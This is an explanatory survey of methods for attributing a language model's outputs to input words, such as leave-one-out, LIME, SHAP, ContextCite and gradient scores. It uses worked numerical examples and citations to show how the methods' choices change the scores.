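# Attributing a language model's output to particular words with influence scores

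## What a word-level influence score measures

A word-level influence score measures how much one word of a text pushed a language model towards a particular output. Such scores are also called attribution, salience or importance scores, and an attribution method is any procedure that takes a model and an input and returns a score for each word. Developers use the scores to look for faults in a model, and people affected by an automated decision may use them to dispute it. Both uses depend on what someone can justifiably conclude from a high or low score, which depends on several decisions that a table of scores rarely shows.

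Take the film review "Great movie for a great nap!" Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, which introduced a software library for comparing attribution methods, ran this sentence through a sentiment classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. The reviewer evidently slept through the film. The classifier missed the joke and gave the label "positive" a probability of 0.92, against 0.06 for "neutral" and 0.01 for "negative". Three attribution methods produced these scores for the positive label:

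| Word | SHAP | LIME | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

SHAP divides credit for the output among the words. LIME fits a surrogate model, a simple imitation of the classifier near this one sentence, and uses the surrogate's weights as scores. The gradient method measures how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in each word's numerical representation. In the SHAP column, the two occurrences of "great" account for most of the total score and "nap" for none, whereas in the LIME column the second "great" pushes hardest away from "positive" and "nap" pushes hardest towards it. Attanasio and colleagues preferred the SHAP scores, mainly because of tests that remove high-scoring words, and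 concluded that "great" skews this classifier towards "positive" regardless of context. That conclusion, though a natural reading of the SHAP column, goes well beyond the scores in it.

### From text to scores

A language model does not operate on words directly. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, and the model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training. Successive layers turn the embeddings into hidden states, one per position, which carry information about the token and its surroundings. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the last step multiplies a hidden state h by a list of weights W_y for each possible output y, and the result is that output's logit, ℓ_y = h · W_y. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

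P(y) = exp(ℓ_y) / Σ_v exp(ℓ_v)

where the sum runs over all the possible outputs v. For the film review one can work backwards from the three probabilities and find that the logit for "positive" stood about 2.67 above the logit for "neutral" and 4.21 above the one for "negative". The logits themselves are beyond recovery, because adding the same constant to all three would leave every probability unchanged.

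A classifier goes through this calculation once, but a generative model repeats it for every token it writes. Each time, the model chooses a token from its whole vocabulary and adds it to its own input. The text it has written so far is called the generated prefix. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inseq* that a classifier therefore yields one column of scores, while a generated answer yields a grid, with a score for every input token with respect to every output token.

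In the film review each token is a whole word, but tokenizers often split words into pieces. One splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending" (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*). One then has to choose how to turn the pieces' scores into a score for the word. If "Expl" gets 0.30 and "anation" gets −0.10, "Explanation" scores 0.20 by adding, 0.30 by taking the maximum and 0.10 by averaging. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, added the scores, which preserves the total over the sentence. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum, which hides a piece that pulls the other way. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages over whole sentences; averaging within a word would dilute a strong piece among weak ones. For Turkish job titles of several tokens, Sarti and colleagues used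 the first token's score. Any merging loses detail about which piece had the influence. *DePass* (2025), whose examples include "Catalonia" split into "Catal" and "onia", notes that a high score on one piece can mark the fragment that triggers the model's memory of the whole word.

### The choices behind a score

Every score measures a word's influence on a single number, which the analyst must choose. For the film review it was the probability of "positive", but it could have been the logit or the logarithm of the probability. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found that even these three can rank the same words differently. For a generated answer, a common choice is the sequence log-probability, which *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) defines as the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, each given the input and the tokens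 before it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability with the token to its probability without it. A token that doubles the probability of the response scores log 2, about 0.69. When a generative model is used as a classifier, the analyst must first find where the label appears in its answer, a difficulty that *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (2024) describes. The analyst can also explain a difference between two outputs, such as why a translation has "she" rather than "he".

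A word's influence score applies to a particular continuation and can differ greatly from one continuation to another. In one example, Miglani and colleagues tell a model that Dave lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and is a lawyer, and ask for his personal interests. The word "Dave" scores 0.47 for "golfing" and −0.45 for "cooking".

When a model generates text, influence scores also depend on which tokens are eligible to receive them. In Nguyen's example, a model has translated "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every preceding token is eligible, much of the credit for "noir" correctly goes to the generated prefix "Le chien est", which helps predict the next word. If the analyst holds the prefix fixed and scores only the prompt, the credit goes to "black". Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure different things, and confusing them leads to errors. Someone investigating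 a false statement in a machine-written summary may see most of the weight on the summary's own earlier words and wrongly conclude that the source document wasn't responsible. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. Smaller exclusions matter too. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* excludes punctuation and formatting marks from scoring to reduce noise, which is reasonable, but the resulting scores can't show whether a model relied on punctuation.

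The hardest choice is how to remove a word. Measuring a word's contribution means comparing the real input with one in which the word is missing, but a neural network has no natural way to represent a missing word. One can delete the word, although this shifts the rest of the sentence. One can replace it with a baseline, a reference input that stands for absence. Or one can draw replacements from a distribution of plausible words, which may or may not depend on the remaining words, as *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) sets out. Current practice varies widely. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of a model that takes both images and text, compares several ways to remove a text token: blocking the model's attention to it, or replacing its embedding with either the padding token's embedding or the average text embedding.

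Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommended an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They conceded that it corresponds to no valid text, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) reported that replacing tokens with zeros gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to" in text classifiers of the time. Madsen and colleagues object more generally that if a model never saw such inputs in training, its response shows how it extrapolates and leaves the word's actual role unknown. Their remedy is to train the model from the start on text with masked tokens, so that it learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". This makes it hard to accept the assurance in *Evaluating and Explaining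 Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) that changing "He is a green hand" to "He is a [MASK] hand" introduces no such artefacts, since that must depend on whether the model in question learned to handle the mask.

A more natural replacement keeps the sentence fluent, but the score then leaves out the effect of anything the original word and its replacement have in common. In a code example, Miglani and colleagues replace "Dave" with "Sarah" and "lawyer" with "doctor". The score for "lawyer" then measures its effect compared with "doctor", without counting what the two professions share.

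Some scores have a sign, which is positive if the word raised the chosen output and negative if it lowered it. The sign depends on that output, not on the word's tone. For example, in a review that a classifier judged negative, *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* found a negative score for "bit", which softened "disappointing". Gradient methods return one number for each dimension of a token's embedding, and whether the token's score has a sign depends on how the analyst combines these numbers. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares the usual ways of combining them. A dot product with the embedding keeps a sign, but a norm does not, because it measures only the overall size of the numbers. A list of "most important words" ranked by a norm can therefore mix words that raised the output with words that lowered it.

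### Completeness, faithfulness, plausibility and interaction

Completeness is a rule of accounting. Sundararajan and colleagues define it as the property that the scores add up to the output on the real input minus the output on the baseline:

Σ_i A_i = f(x) − f(x′)

where A_i is the score of word i, x the real input and x′ the baseline. If the film review gets 0.92 and the baseline 0.40, complete scores for the review total 0.52. The property is worth having, since without it one cannot read a score as a share of anything. (The SHAP column above adds up to 0.98, more than the whole probability of "positive" and more than rounding can explain, so its entries are not plain shares of that probability.) It is also weak. Giving each of the seven tokens exactly one seventh of 0.52 would satisfy it perfectly. And a complete method faithfully divides up whatever number it receives, however meaningless.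 The raw logits of GPT-2, an early generative model, can sit around −100 for the very token the model favours, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) warns that complete scores for such a logit mostly explain an arbitrary offset. Its remedy is to subtract the average logit first.

Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping them separate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. A table that showed "nap" counting against "positive" would look sensible to anyone who got the joke, even if the classifier ignored the word. A high score for an exclamation mark looks absurd, but it is faithful if the classifier relies on exclamation marks. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful.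 Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. It would help people make better decisions but teach them nothing about how the model works.

There is no agreed test of faithfulness. Madsen and colleagues propose two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and the interventions must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. The second condition rules out many of the baselines above. It also suits the model that Madsen and colleagues built, and Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier warning that interpretability by design must be verified like any other claim applies here.

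Words interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. "Green hand" means a novice, which neither word conveys alone. Bastings and colleagues built cleaner cases by planting pairs of artificial tokens in training texts. The order of the two tokens decided the label, and neither token predicted anything by itself. A list of one score per word cannot represent such a rule. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that the usual coloured displays of scores rest on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse.

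### Removal, credit and reasons

Readers of a table of influence scores have at least three questions: what the output would be without a given word, how credit for the output should be shared among the words, and why the model produced that output.

The removal question is the most straightforward. Madsen and colleagues write the score of token i as ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x∖i), the logit with the token present minus the logit with a baseline in its place. Once the analyst has fixed the output and the baseline, the question has a definite answer that anyone with access to the model can check. That answer may still mislead. If either "great" alone were enough to make the film review "positive", removing one at a time would change nothing and both would score zero, even though removing both together would change the label.

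Sharing credit avoids that result, because the scores must add up to the total, but it requires a rule for dividing the credit, and reasonable rules give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues, who drew on the economics of splitting a joint cost, give a small example. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the baseline is zero for both. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

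| Rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each input separately | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Removing either input reduces the output to zero, so each gets full credit and the scores add up to twice the actual change. Integrated Gradients, which follows the output as all the inputs grow together from the baseline, gives all the credit to x₁, the input that limits the output. Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, average over the orders in which the inputs could be added and split the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues write of the last two results that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". They are surely right. The function is completely known, and the rules differ only in what they count as a fair share, so further study of the function could not show which division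 is the true one.

Neither kind of score shows why a model produced its output. The function x₁/2 + x₂/6 has the same output as the earlier function at the same input, and the same Shapley values of ½ and ½, but it only adds its weighted inputs, with no interaction between them. Functions that work differently can therefore have identical scores. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they list interactions and the logic of the network among the things they have not addressed. Word-level scores also don't measure the influence of training documents, which concerns how the output would differ if the model had learned from other texts.

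People read reasons into influence scores. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish the causal account of a decision from the human-like intentions that observers attribute to it. When a translation system keeps rendering "doctor" with masculine forms, users may conclude that it believes doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs. Similarly, a reader may take highlighted words to be the model's reasons for its output, when the highlights show only which words the output was sensitive to or which words received credit under the method's rule for dividing it.

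For example, the scores make it a good hypothesis that "great" skews the classifier regardless of context, but they come from one sentence and the hypothesis is about many. Testing it would require other reviews that use "great" in complaints and in irony, the same reviews with "great" replaced by a neutral word, and a comparison with other words of praise. The comparison is needed because the classifier may fail to detect irony in general, and "great" may just happen to be the word of praise in this sentence.

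## Scores from removing or replacing words

The most direct way to test whether a word affects a model's output is to remove it and run the model again. Many attribution methods do some version of this, and most of them work without access to the model's internals. They differ in how many words they remove at once, what they replace them with, and how they calculate each word's score from the outputs. These choices can reverse the sign of a score, even in a two-word text.

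Suppose a classifier gives these scores for positive sentiment:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| bad | −3 |
| not bad | +1 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is ordinary. Each word is negative alone, and the phrase is mildly positive.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time and scores each word by how much the model's output drops. Suppose the output for the review "not bad" is 1. Removing "not" leaves "bad", with an output of −3, so "not" scores 1 − (−3) = 4. Removing "bad" leaves "not", with an output of −1, so "bad" scores 1 − (−1) = 2. The two scores total 6, although the output for the whole review is only 1. A text of n words needs n + 1 calls to the model, one for the full text and one for each removed word.

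A positive score for "bad" is correct, although it looks odd, because deleting "bad" from this review lowers the classifier's output by 2.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the method to three recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. The networks graded film reviews, and the score was the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct grade. A negative score meant that the word had misled the network. "Revelatory", for example, scored −0.90 in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a review with a negative label. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the most accurate network and 3.3 in the least accurate, and Li and colleagues concluded that the better networks were more sensitive to sentiment words. Part of that gap may come from the formula, which divides each change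 by the original log-likelihood and so tends to give confident networks larger scores. If removing a word lowers the probability of the correct grade from 0.99 to 0.90, the relative change is about 9.5. If it lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.51, also nine points, the relative change is about 0.3.

Li and colleagues also trained a second model, by trial and error, to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. This technique can catch duplicates, such as the two occurrences of "great" in the film review about the nap.

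### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier from its inputs and outputs alone. It removes many words at once and infers each word's contribution from the pattern of results:

1. Pick a random number of words, remove that many at random, and repeat until there are N partial texts.
2. Run the model on each partial text.
3. Weight each partial text by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weights fall.
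4. Fit a linear formula, g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, to the outputs, with errors on heavily weighted texts counting for more. Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, and wᵢ becomes the word's score.

Ribeiro and colleagues also limited how many words could have a non-zero weight. They chose those words with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero. A LIME score of zero may therefore mean only that LASSO did not select the word. Their version for text recorded only whether a word appeared anywhere in the text, so removing "great" would have removed every copy. In the film review example, however, each occurrence of a word has its own LIME score.

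With two words there are only four partial texts, so the regression can be solved by hand. If all four have equal weight, "not" scores +1.5 and "bad" scores −0.5. If the full review has weight 1, each one-word text ½ and the empty text 1/10, "not" scores +3 and "bad" scores +1. As the weight of the empty text approaches zero, the scores approach the leave-one-out scores. The sign of the score for "bad" therefore depends on how steeply the analyst chooses to make the weights fall as words are removed.

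No linear formula fits all four values. The equal-weight version predicts −0.25 for "not bad" itself, which the classifier scores at +1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be too non-linear for any linear explanation to be faithful, even close to the original text. They suggested estimating how well the explanation fits and showing that estimate to the user. Without it, a reader can't tell how closely the surrogate matches the model.

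In a timing example from Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop with N = 5,000 partial texts and a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees. Making 5,000 calls to a large language model takes far more computation. Because the partial texts are random, two runs can also give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users should not overlook.

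LIME can still help people find shortcuts that a model has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that separated atheist from Christian newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". They then checked the training data to see where the shortcut came from, and found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the texts and that 99% of those texts belonged to the atheism class.

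### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. To compute them for a text, we add its words to an empty page in every possible order, each in its original position, and average the change in score that each word causes. Adding "not" first moves the score from 0 to −1, and adding "bad" then moves it to +1. Adding "bad" first moves the score from 0 to −3, and adding "not" then moves it to +1. The Shapley values are therefore (−1 + 4)/2 = +1.5 for "not" and (−3 + 2)/2 = −0.5 for "bad". These add up to 1, the score of the review.

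The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of words that excludes word i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before word i.

Leave-one-out gives "bad" a positive score and Shapley values give it a negative one because "not" and "bad" interact. Their separate effects add up to −4, but the phrase scores +1, so the interaction is 1 − (−4) = 5. Leave-one-out adds all 5 points to each word's separate effect, since removing either word also removes the interaction. This gives −1 + 5 = 4 for "not" and −3 + 5 = 2 for "bad". Shapley values add half the interaction to each word, which gives −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 for "not" and −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 for "bad".

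| Method | "not" | "bad" | Total | Calls for n words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +4 | +2 | 6 | n + 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | N, often thousands |
| LIME, weights 1, ½ and 1/10 | +3 | +1 | 4 | N, often thousands |
| Shapley values, exact | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2ⁿ |

Both signs for "bad" are correct, but they support different conclusions. Someone who sees the Shapley value of −0.5 might expect the review to become more positive without "bad", but removing the word lowers the score from +1 to −1. The leave-one-out score of +2 might lead someone to conclude that the classifier treats "bad" as praise, although the word alone scores −3.

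Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of words, which takes 128 calls for a seven-token review, about a million for 20 words and roughly 10⁹⁰ for 300. In practice, analysts sample random orders, at about n calls per order for n words, and accept some error. The Shapley value of "bad" is −0.5, but a single order gives either −3 or +2. The average would typically be two standard errors below zero only after about 100 random orders. Small Shapley values estimated from a few orders may therefore have the wrong sign.

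Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a model's expected output given the words that remain. They proved that these are the only additive scores with three properties they considered desirable. They also found a cheaper way to estimate them, Kernel SHAP, which keeps LIME's regression but replaces its proximity weights. A partial text that keeps k of n words gets the weight

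(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. For seven words, a text with one word left has the same weight as a text with one word missing, 1/7, while a text with three words left has only 1/70. LIME's weights favour texts close to the original, but Kernel SHAP's favour both extremes. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, which forces the formula to match the model exactly on both.

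The expected output is hard to compute because it requires averaging over all the words that could plausibly fill the gaps. Lundberg and Lee simplify this by assuming that the inputs are independent and, optionally, that the model is linear. Under both assumptions, average values can replace the missing inputs. Neither assumption suits language, where neighbouring words depend heavily on each other.

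*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by calculating Shapley values for a voting scheme instead of the language model. It stores every token of a source text with a numerical summary of the words before it. For each token in the answer, it then finds the stored tokens with the most similar summaries, and these vote on what comes next. Exact Shapley values for this scheme take a manageable amount of computation, which grows with the square of the number of tokens, but they are not exact for the language model. A source token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the answer token, because only then does its vote help. The method therefore suits tracing copied names and dates, but "not" and "bad" could never get credit for the answer "positive".

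### Long inputs and generated answers

A generated answer may draw on an article of a thousand words, and each call to a large model takes time or money. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of calls by assuming that an answer depends on only a few parts of its source. Their method usually scores sentences. It drops each sentence with probability one half, runs the model on the rest and records the probability p of the original answer. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), which suits a linear formula better because it has no upper or lower limit. It then fits the formula with LASSO and uses the weights as scores.

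Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 runs were enough in their experiments, including one example with a source of 98 sentences about Antarctica. Ordinary regression can't recover 98 unknown weights from 32 observations, but LASSO can if nearly all the weights are zero. In that example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect. In theory, the required number of runs grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter, so a longer source requires few extra runs, but an answer that draws on many sentences requires many more. Explaining a whole answer takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, and the same runs can be used to explain every statement in it.

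ContextCite approximates leave-one-out only where the parts of the source don't interact, although *AttriBoT* (2024) describes it as an approximation to leave-one-out. ContextCite gives equal weight to all partial texts, so apart from LASSO's shrinkage it would score "not" and "bad" at +1.5 and −0.5, while leave-one-out scores them at +4 and +2. *AttriBoT* instead speeds up leave-one-out, for example by running a smaller model in place of the target model. It found that the smaller the model, the less its scores matched the target model's.

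The assumption that few parts matter is weaker for words. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored individual words for Llama-3-8B on questions about short passages, the scores predicted the effect of random deletions less well than sentence scores had on other tasks. They suggested that this was because an answer may depend on many words, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. In one example, the model correctly answered that no points were scored in the third quarter of a football game. The word "scoreless" in the sentence about that quarter received an influence score of 14.1, but a word in a similar phrase about the first quarter received 7.09. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same approach to tokens and justifies LASSO on the grounds that a model uses few sources, but the evidence it cites is ContextCite's.

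In at least one test, ContextCite usually gave the highest score to the text known to have caused the model's answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in source texts to hijack the answer. The hidden instruction had the highest score in about 99% of cases with Llama-3-8B and in 85% to 90% with a smaller model, Phi-3-mini.

Low scores need more caution. If two sentences contain the same fact, dropping one changes little, and a linear formula may misjudge both. If the model learned the fact in training, it may produce the answer without the source, even where the source supports it. The generated prefix can also hide a dependence on the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the model's previous sentence, so the passage with the birth date may get no credit for it. They suggest holding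 back a few partial texts to check whether the fitted formula predicts the results for them. This would expose a poor fit but not the hidden dependence on the birth date, because the prefix stays fixed in every run.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a framework that reduces the number of model calls by scoring sentences first, then splitting the most influential ones into phrases or words and scoring again. For an article of 40 sentences with 25 words each, leave-one-out on every word needs 1,000 partial texts. Scoring the 40 sentences, then the 75 words of the top three along with the other 37 sentences, needs 152. This approach relies on influential words being in influential sentences. A sentence containing one word with a strong positive influence and another with a strong negative influence may score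 near zero, in which case MExGen would not score its words separately.

At each stage, MExGen can use leave-one-out or one of two other methods, L-SHAP and C-LIME, whose computation grows in proportion to the number of units. L-SHAP computes a Shapley-style average over nearby words only. It would detect the interaction between "not" and "bad" in "not bad", but not if a long clause separated the two words. C-LIME limits the number of partial texts to a multiple of the number of units, such as ten times as many, and removes only a few units at a time. Removing so few keeps the partial texts close to the original and moves the scores towards those of leave-one-out.

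### When the model returns only text

Many commercial models return an answer without its probabilities, but an attribution method still needs a number. MExGen therefore uses what Monteiro Paes and colleagues call scalarizers, functions that turn output text into a number. When probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. Otherwise, the model generates a new answer to each altered input, and MExGen measures how similar that answer is to the original, for instance by comparing embeddings of the two texts or using a separate model to check whether one implies the other.

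A log-probability scalarizer can register a small change in how likely the original answer is, even if the model would still write the same words. A text-similarity scalarizer registers nothing until the words change, and its score then depends on what the similarity measure counts as a difference. A measure that overlooks a dropped "not" would give "not" no credit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some text-only scalarizers gave scores close to those from log-probability, though this depended on the model and the task.

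Most models also choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ even when the prompt is the same. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with this by comparing groups of answers. Their Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and samples many answers to the original and changed prompts. It converts the answers to embeddings and computes the energy distance between the groups, 2A − B − C, where A is the average distance between answers from different groups, and B and C are the average distances within each group. If the replacement made no difference, answers should be about as far apart across the groups as within them. The method averages the result over several neighbours and over every occurrence of the token.

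A prompt of 50 tokens, with five neighbours for each token and 20 answers to every version of the prompt, would need 5,020 complete answers. The scores show that the answers changed but not in which direction. They also measure sensitivity to a small change of wording, not to the word's presence. If the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "terrible", "bad" may score low even where the answer depends on it. If the nearest neighbour is "good", which embeddings often place close to "bad", then "bad" will probably score high.

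Rauba and colleagues give each token a p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce so large a difference. They also average these over neighbours, and an average of p-values lacks the usual guarantee against false alarms. The method seems best suited to finding things to investigate, which is how they use it. In one of their examples, the answers to a request for legal advice were sensitive to a person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

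Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, collect prompts and answers from the target model and train a surrogate to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns from the surrogate to pick out the prompt sentences behind a given part of an answer. Once both are trained, explaining an answer requires no further calls to the target model. However, the surrogate learns mainly which prompts and answers go together, and a sentence can match an answer well without having influenced it. Rezaee and colleagues therefore call their scores observational, not causal.

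### Trying every word in the vocabulary

The log-ratio score in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* requires the probability of the response without a given token. Instead of deleting the token or choosing one replacement, the method averages over every token that could fill the gap:

A = log [ P(r | p) / Σ_w P(r | p_w) B(w) ]

P(r | p) is the probability of the response r given the actual prompt p. The prompt p_w has token w in the gap, and B(w) is the probability of w given the rest of the prompt. Language models predict from left to right, so they don't supply B(w) directly, but Bayes' rule gives it. Each candidate's probability given the earlier words is multiplied by the probability of the later words with that candidate in the gap. Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all candidates gives B(w).

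Suppose a response has probability 0.4 when the prompt contains "not" and 0.1 with any other word in its place. If the model gives "not" a 50% chance of filling the gap, the response's average probability is 0.25 and "not" scores log(0.4/0.25), or about 0.47. If the chance is 95%, the average rises to 0.385 and the score falls to about 0.04. The response depends on "not" just as much in both cases. A token's score can't exceed log(1/B), where B is its probability of filling the gap. A score near zero can mean that the word is irrelevant, or that the model could easily have guessed it from the rest of the prompt.

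To help separate these cases, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* also computes entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about which token belongs in the gap. Across eight small models and seven prompts, scores near zero mostly occurred where entropy was low, meaning the token was predictable. The exceptions were two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

A negative score means that other tokens would, on average, have made the response more likely. One prompt contained a text about the Cassini spacecraft, labeled "Passage", and then asked for Cassini's launch date. A Llama model with about a billion parameters gave a garbled reply, and the token "age" in "Passage" had a negative score. The model preferred "entence", as in "Sentence". Changing the label to either "Sentence" or the nonsense word "Passentence" produced a coherent answer.

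The method requires one evaluation for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a 40-token prompt requires around two million evaluations. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* suggests limiting the sum to the most probable candidates, which should eliminate most of these evaluations. The method also needs probabilities for text that the analyst supplies, including the prompt itself, and few commercial services provide them.

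### Scores for groups of words

The conflict over "bad" disappears if the interaction gets its own score, with −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and +5 for the pair. These three numbers reproduce the classifier's output on all four texts. This method is hard to scale because a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and over 75 million groups of five.

*SPEX* (2025) searches for the important groups without listing every possible one. It assumes that only a few groups matter and that each is small. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction joined the three sentences that human annotators had marked as relevant. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for a text of 100 parts. Their method, also called ProxySPEX, needs roughly a tenth as many. It masks random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a series of small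 decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, then extracts the strongest interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on film reviews and image captions.

Butler and colleagues tested how well such scores predict a model's output on new random masks. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, which had one weight per word or other input part and no terms for interactions. LASSO stopped improving as the number of model calls grew.

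Butler and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which SHAP scores predicted outputs worse than guessing the average every time. The two-word review shows how this can happen. Adding up its Shapley values predicts +1.5 for "not" alone and −0.5 for "bad" alone, but the true scores are −1 and −3. The squared errors total 12.5, against 8.75 for guessing the average of the four scores. Shapley values can therefore divide credit for one output reasonably but still poorly predict what the model would do with part of the text.

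ProxySPEX is efficient because it relies on the observation that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Butler and colleagues found this in more than 80% of the cases they checked, on 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. The finding is partly a result of their mathematics, which assigns some influence to each word separately even when two words matter only together. Pairs in which each word reverses the other's effect and has no average effect of its own are hard to find, because the method uses decision trees that add one word at a time, and neither word alone indicates that the pair matters.

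Long texts also still require many model calls. At the smallest budget that Butler and colleagues tested, a 300-word review needs about 4,900 calls, compared with 301 for leave-one-out.

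## Scores from gradients, attention and other internal signals

Anyone with access to a model's internals can avoid most of these repeated calls. A model computes hidden states and attention weights whenever it processes a text, and the software used to train it can also compute how the output would respond to a small change in any token's embedding. Several families of methods turn these quantities into influence scores, often with little more computation than running the model once. Unlike a removal score, which measures the effect of leaving a word out, an internal score needs a further argument or test to connect it to any change in the model's behavior.

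### Gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to a token's embedding is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes the slopes for every token in one backward pass. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 0.027 seconds for one such pass, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

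How an analyst combines these slopes into one score can change the score's sign as well as its size. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the gradient is (3, −4).

| Reduction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | √(3² + 4²) | 5 |
| L1 norm | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| Mean | (3 − 4)/2 | −0.5 |
| Product with the input | 2 × 3 + 1 × (−4) | 2 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the L2 norm is the largest change in the output, per unit of distance, that a small move of the embedding can produce. The mean is harder to interpret because it measures the effect of increasing every number in the embedding equally, which doesn't correspond to any change of wording. The product with the input, usually known as gradient times input, estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. It approximates removal with an all-zero baseline and takes little compute. Here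 it has the opposite sign to the mean.

The approximation assumes that the slope at the real input stays the same as the input is reduced to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample, a function that equals x from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though reducing x to 0 would lower the function from 1 to 0.

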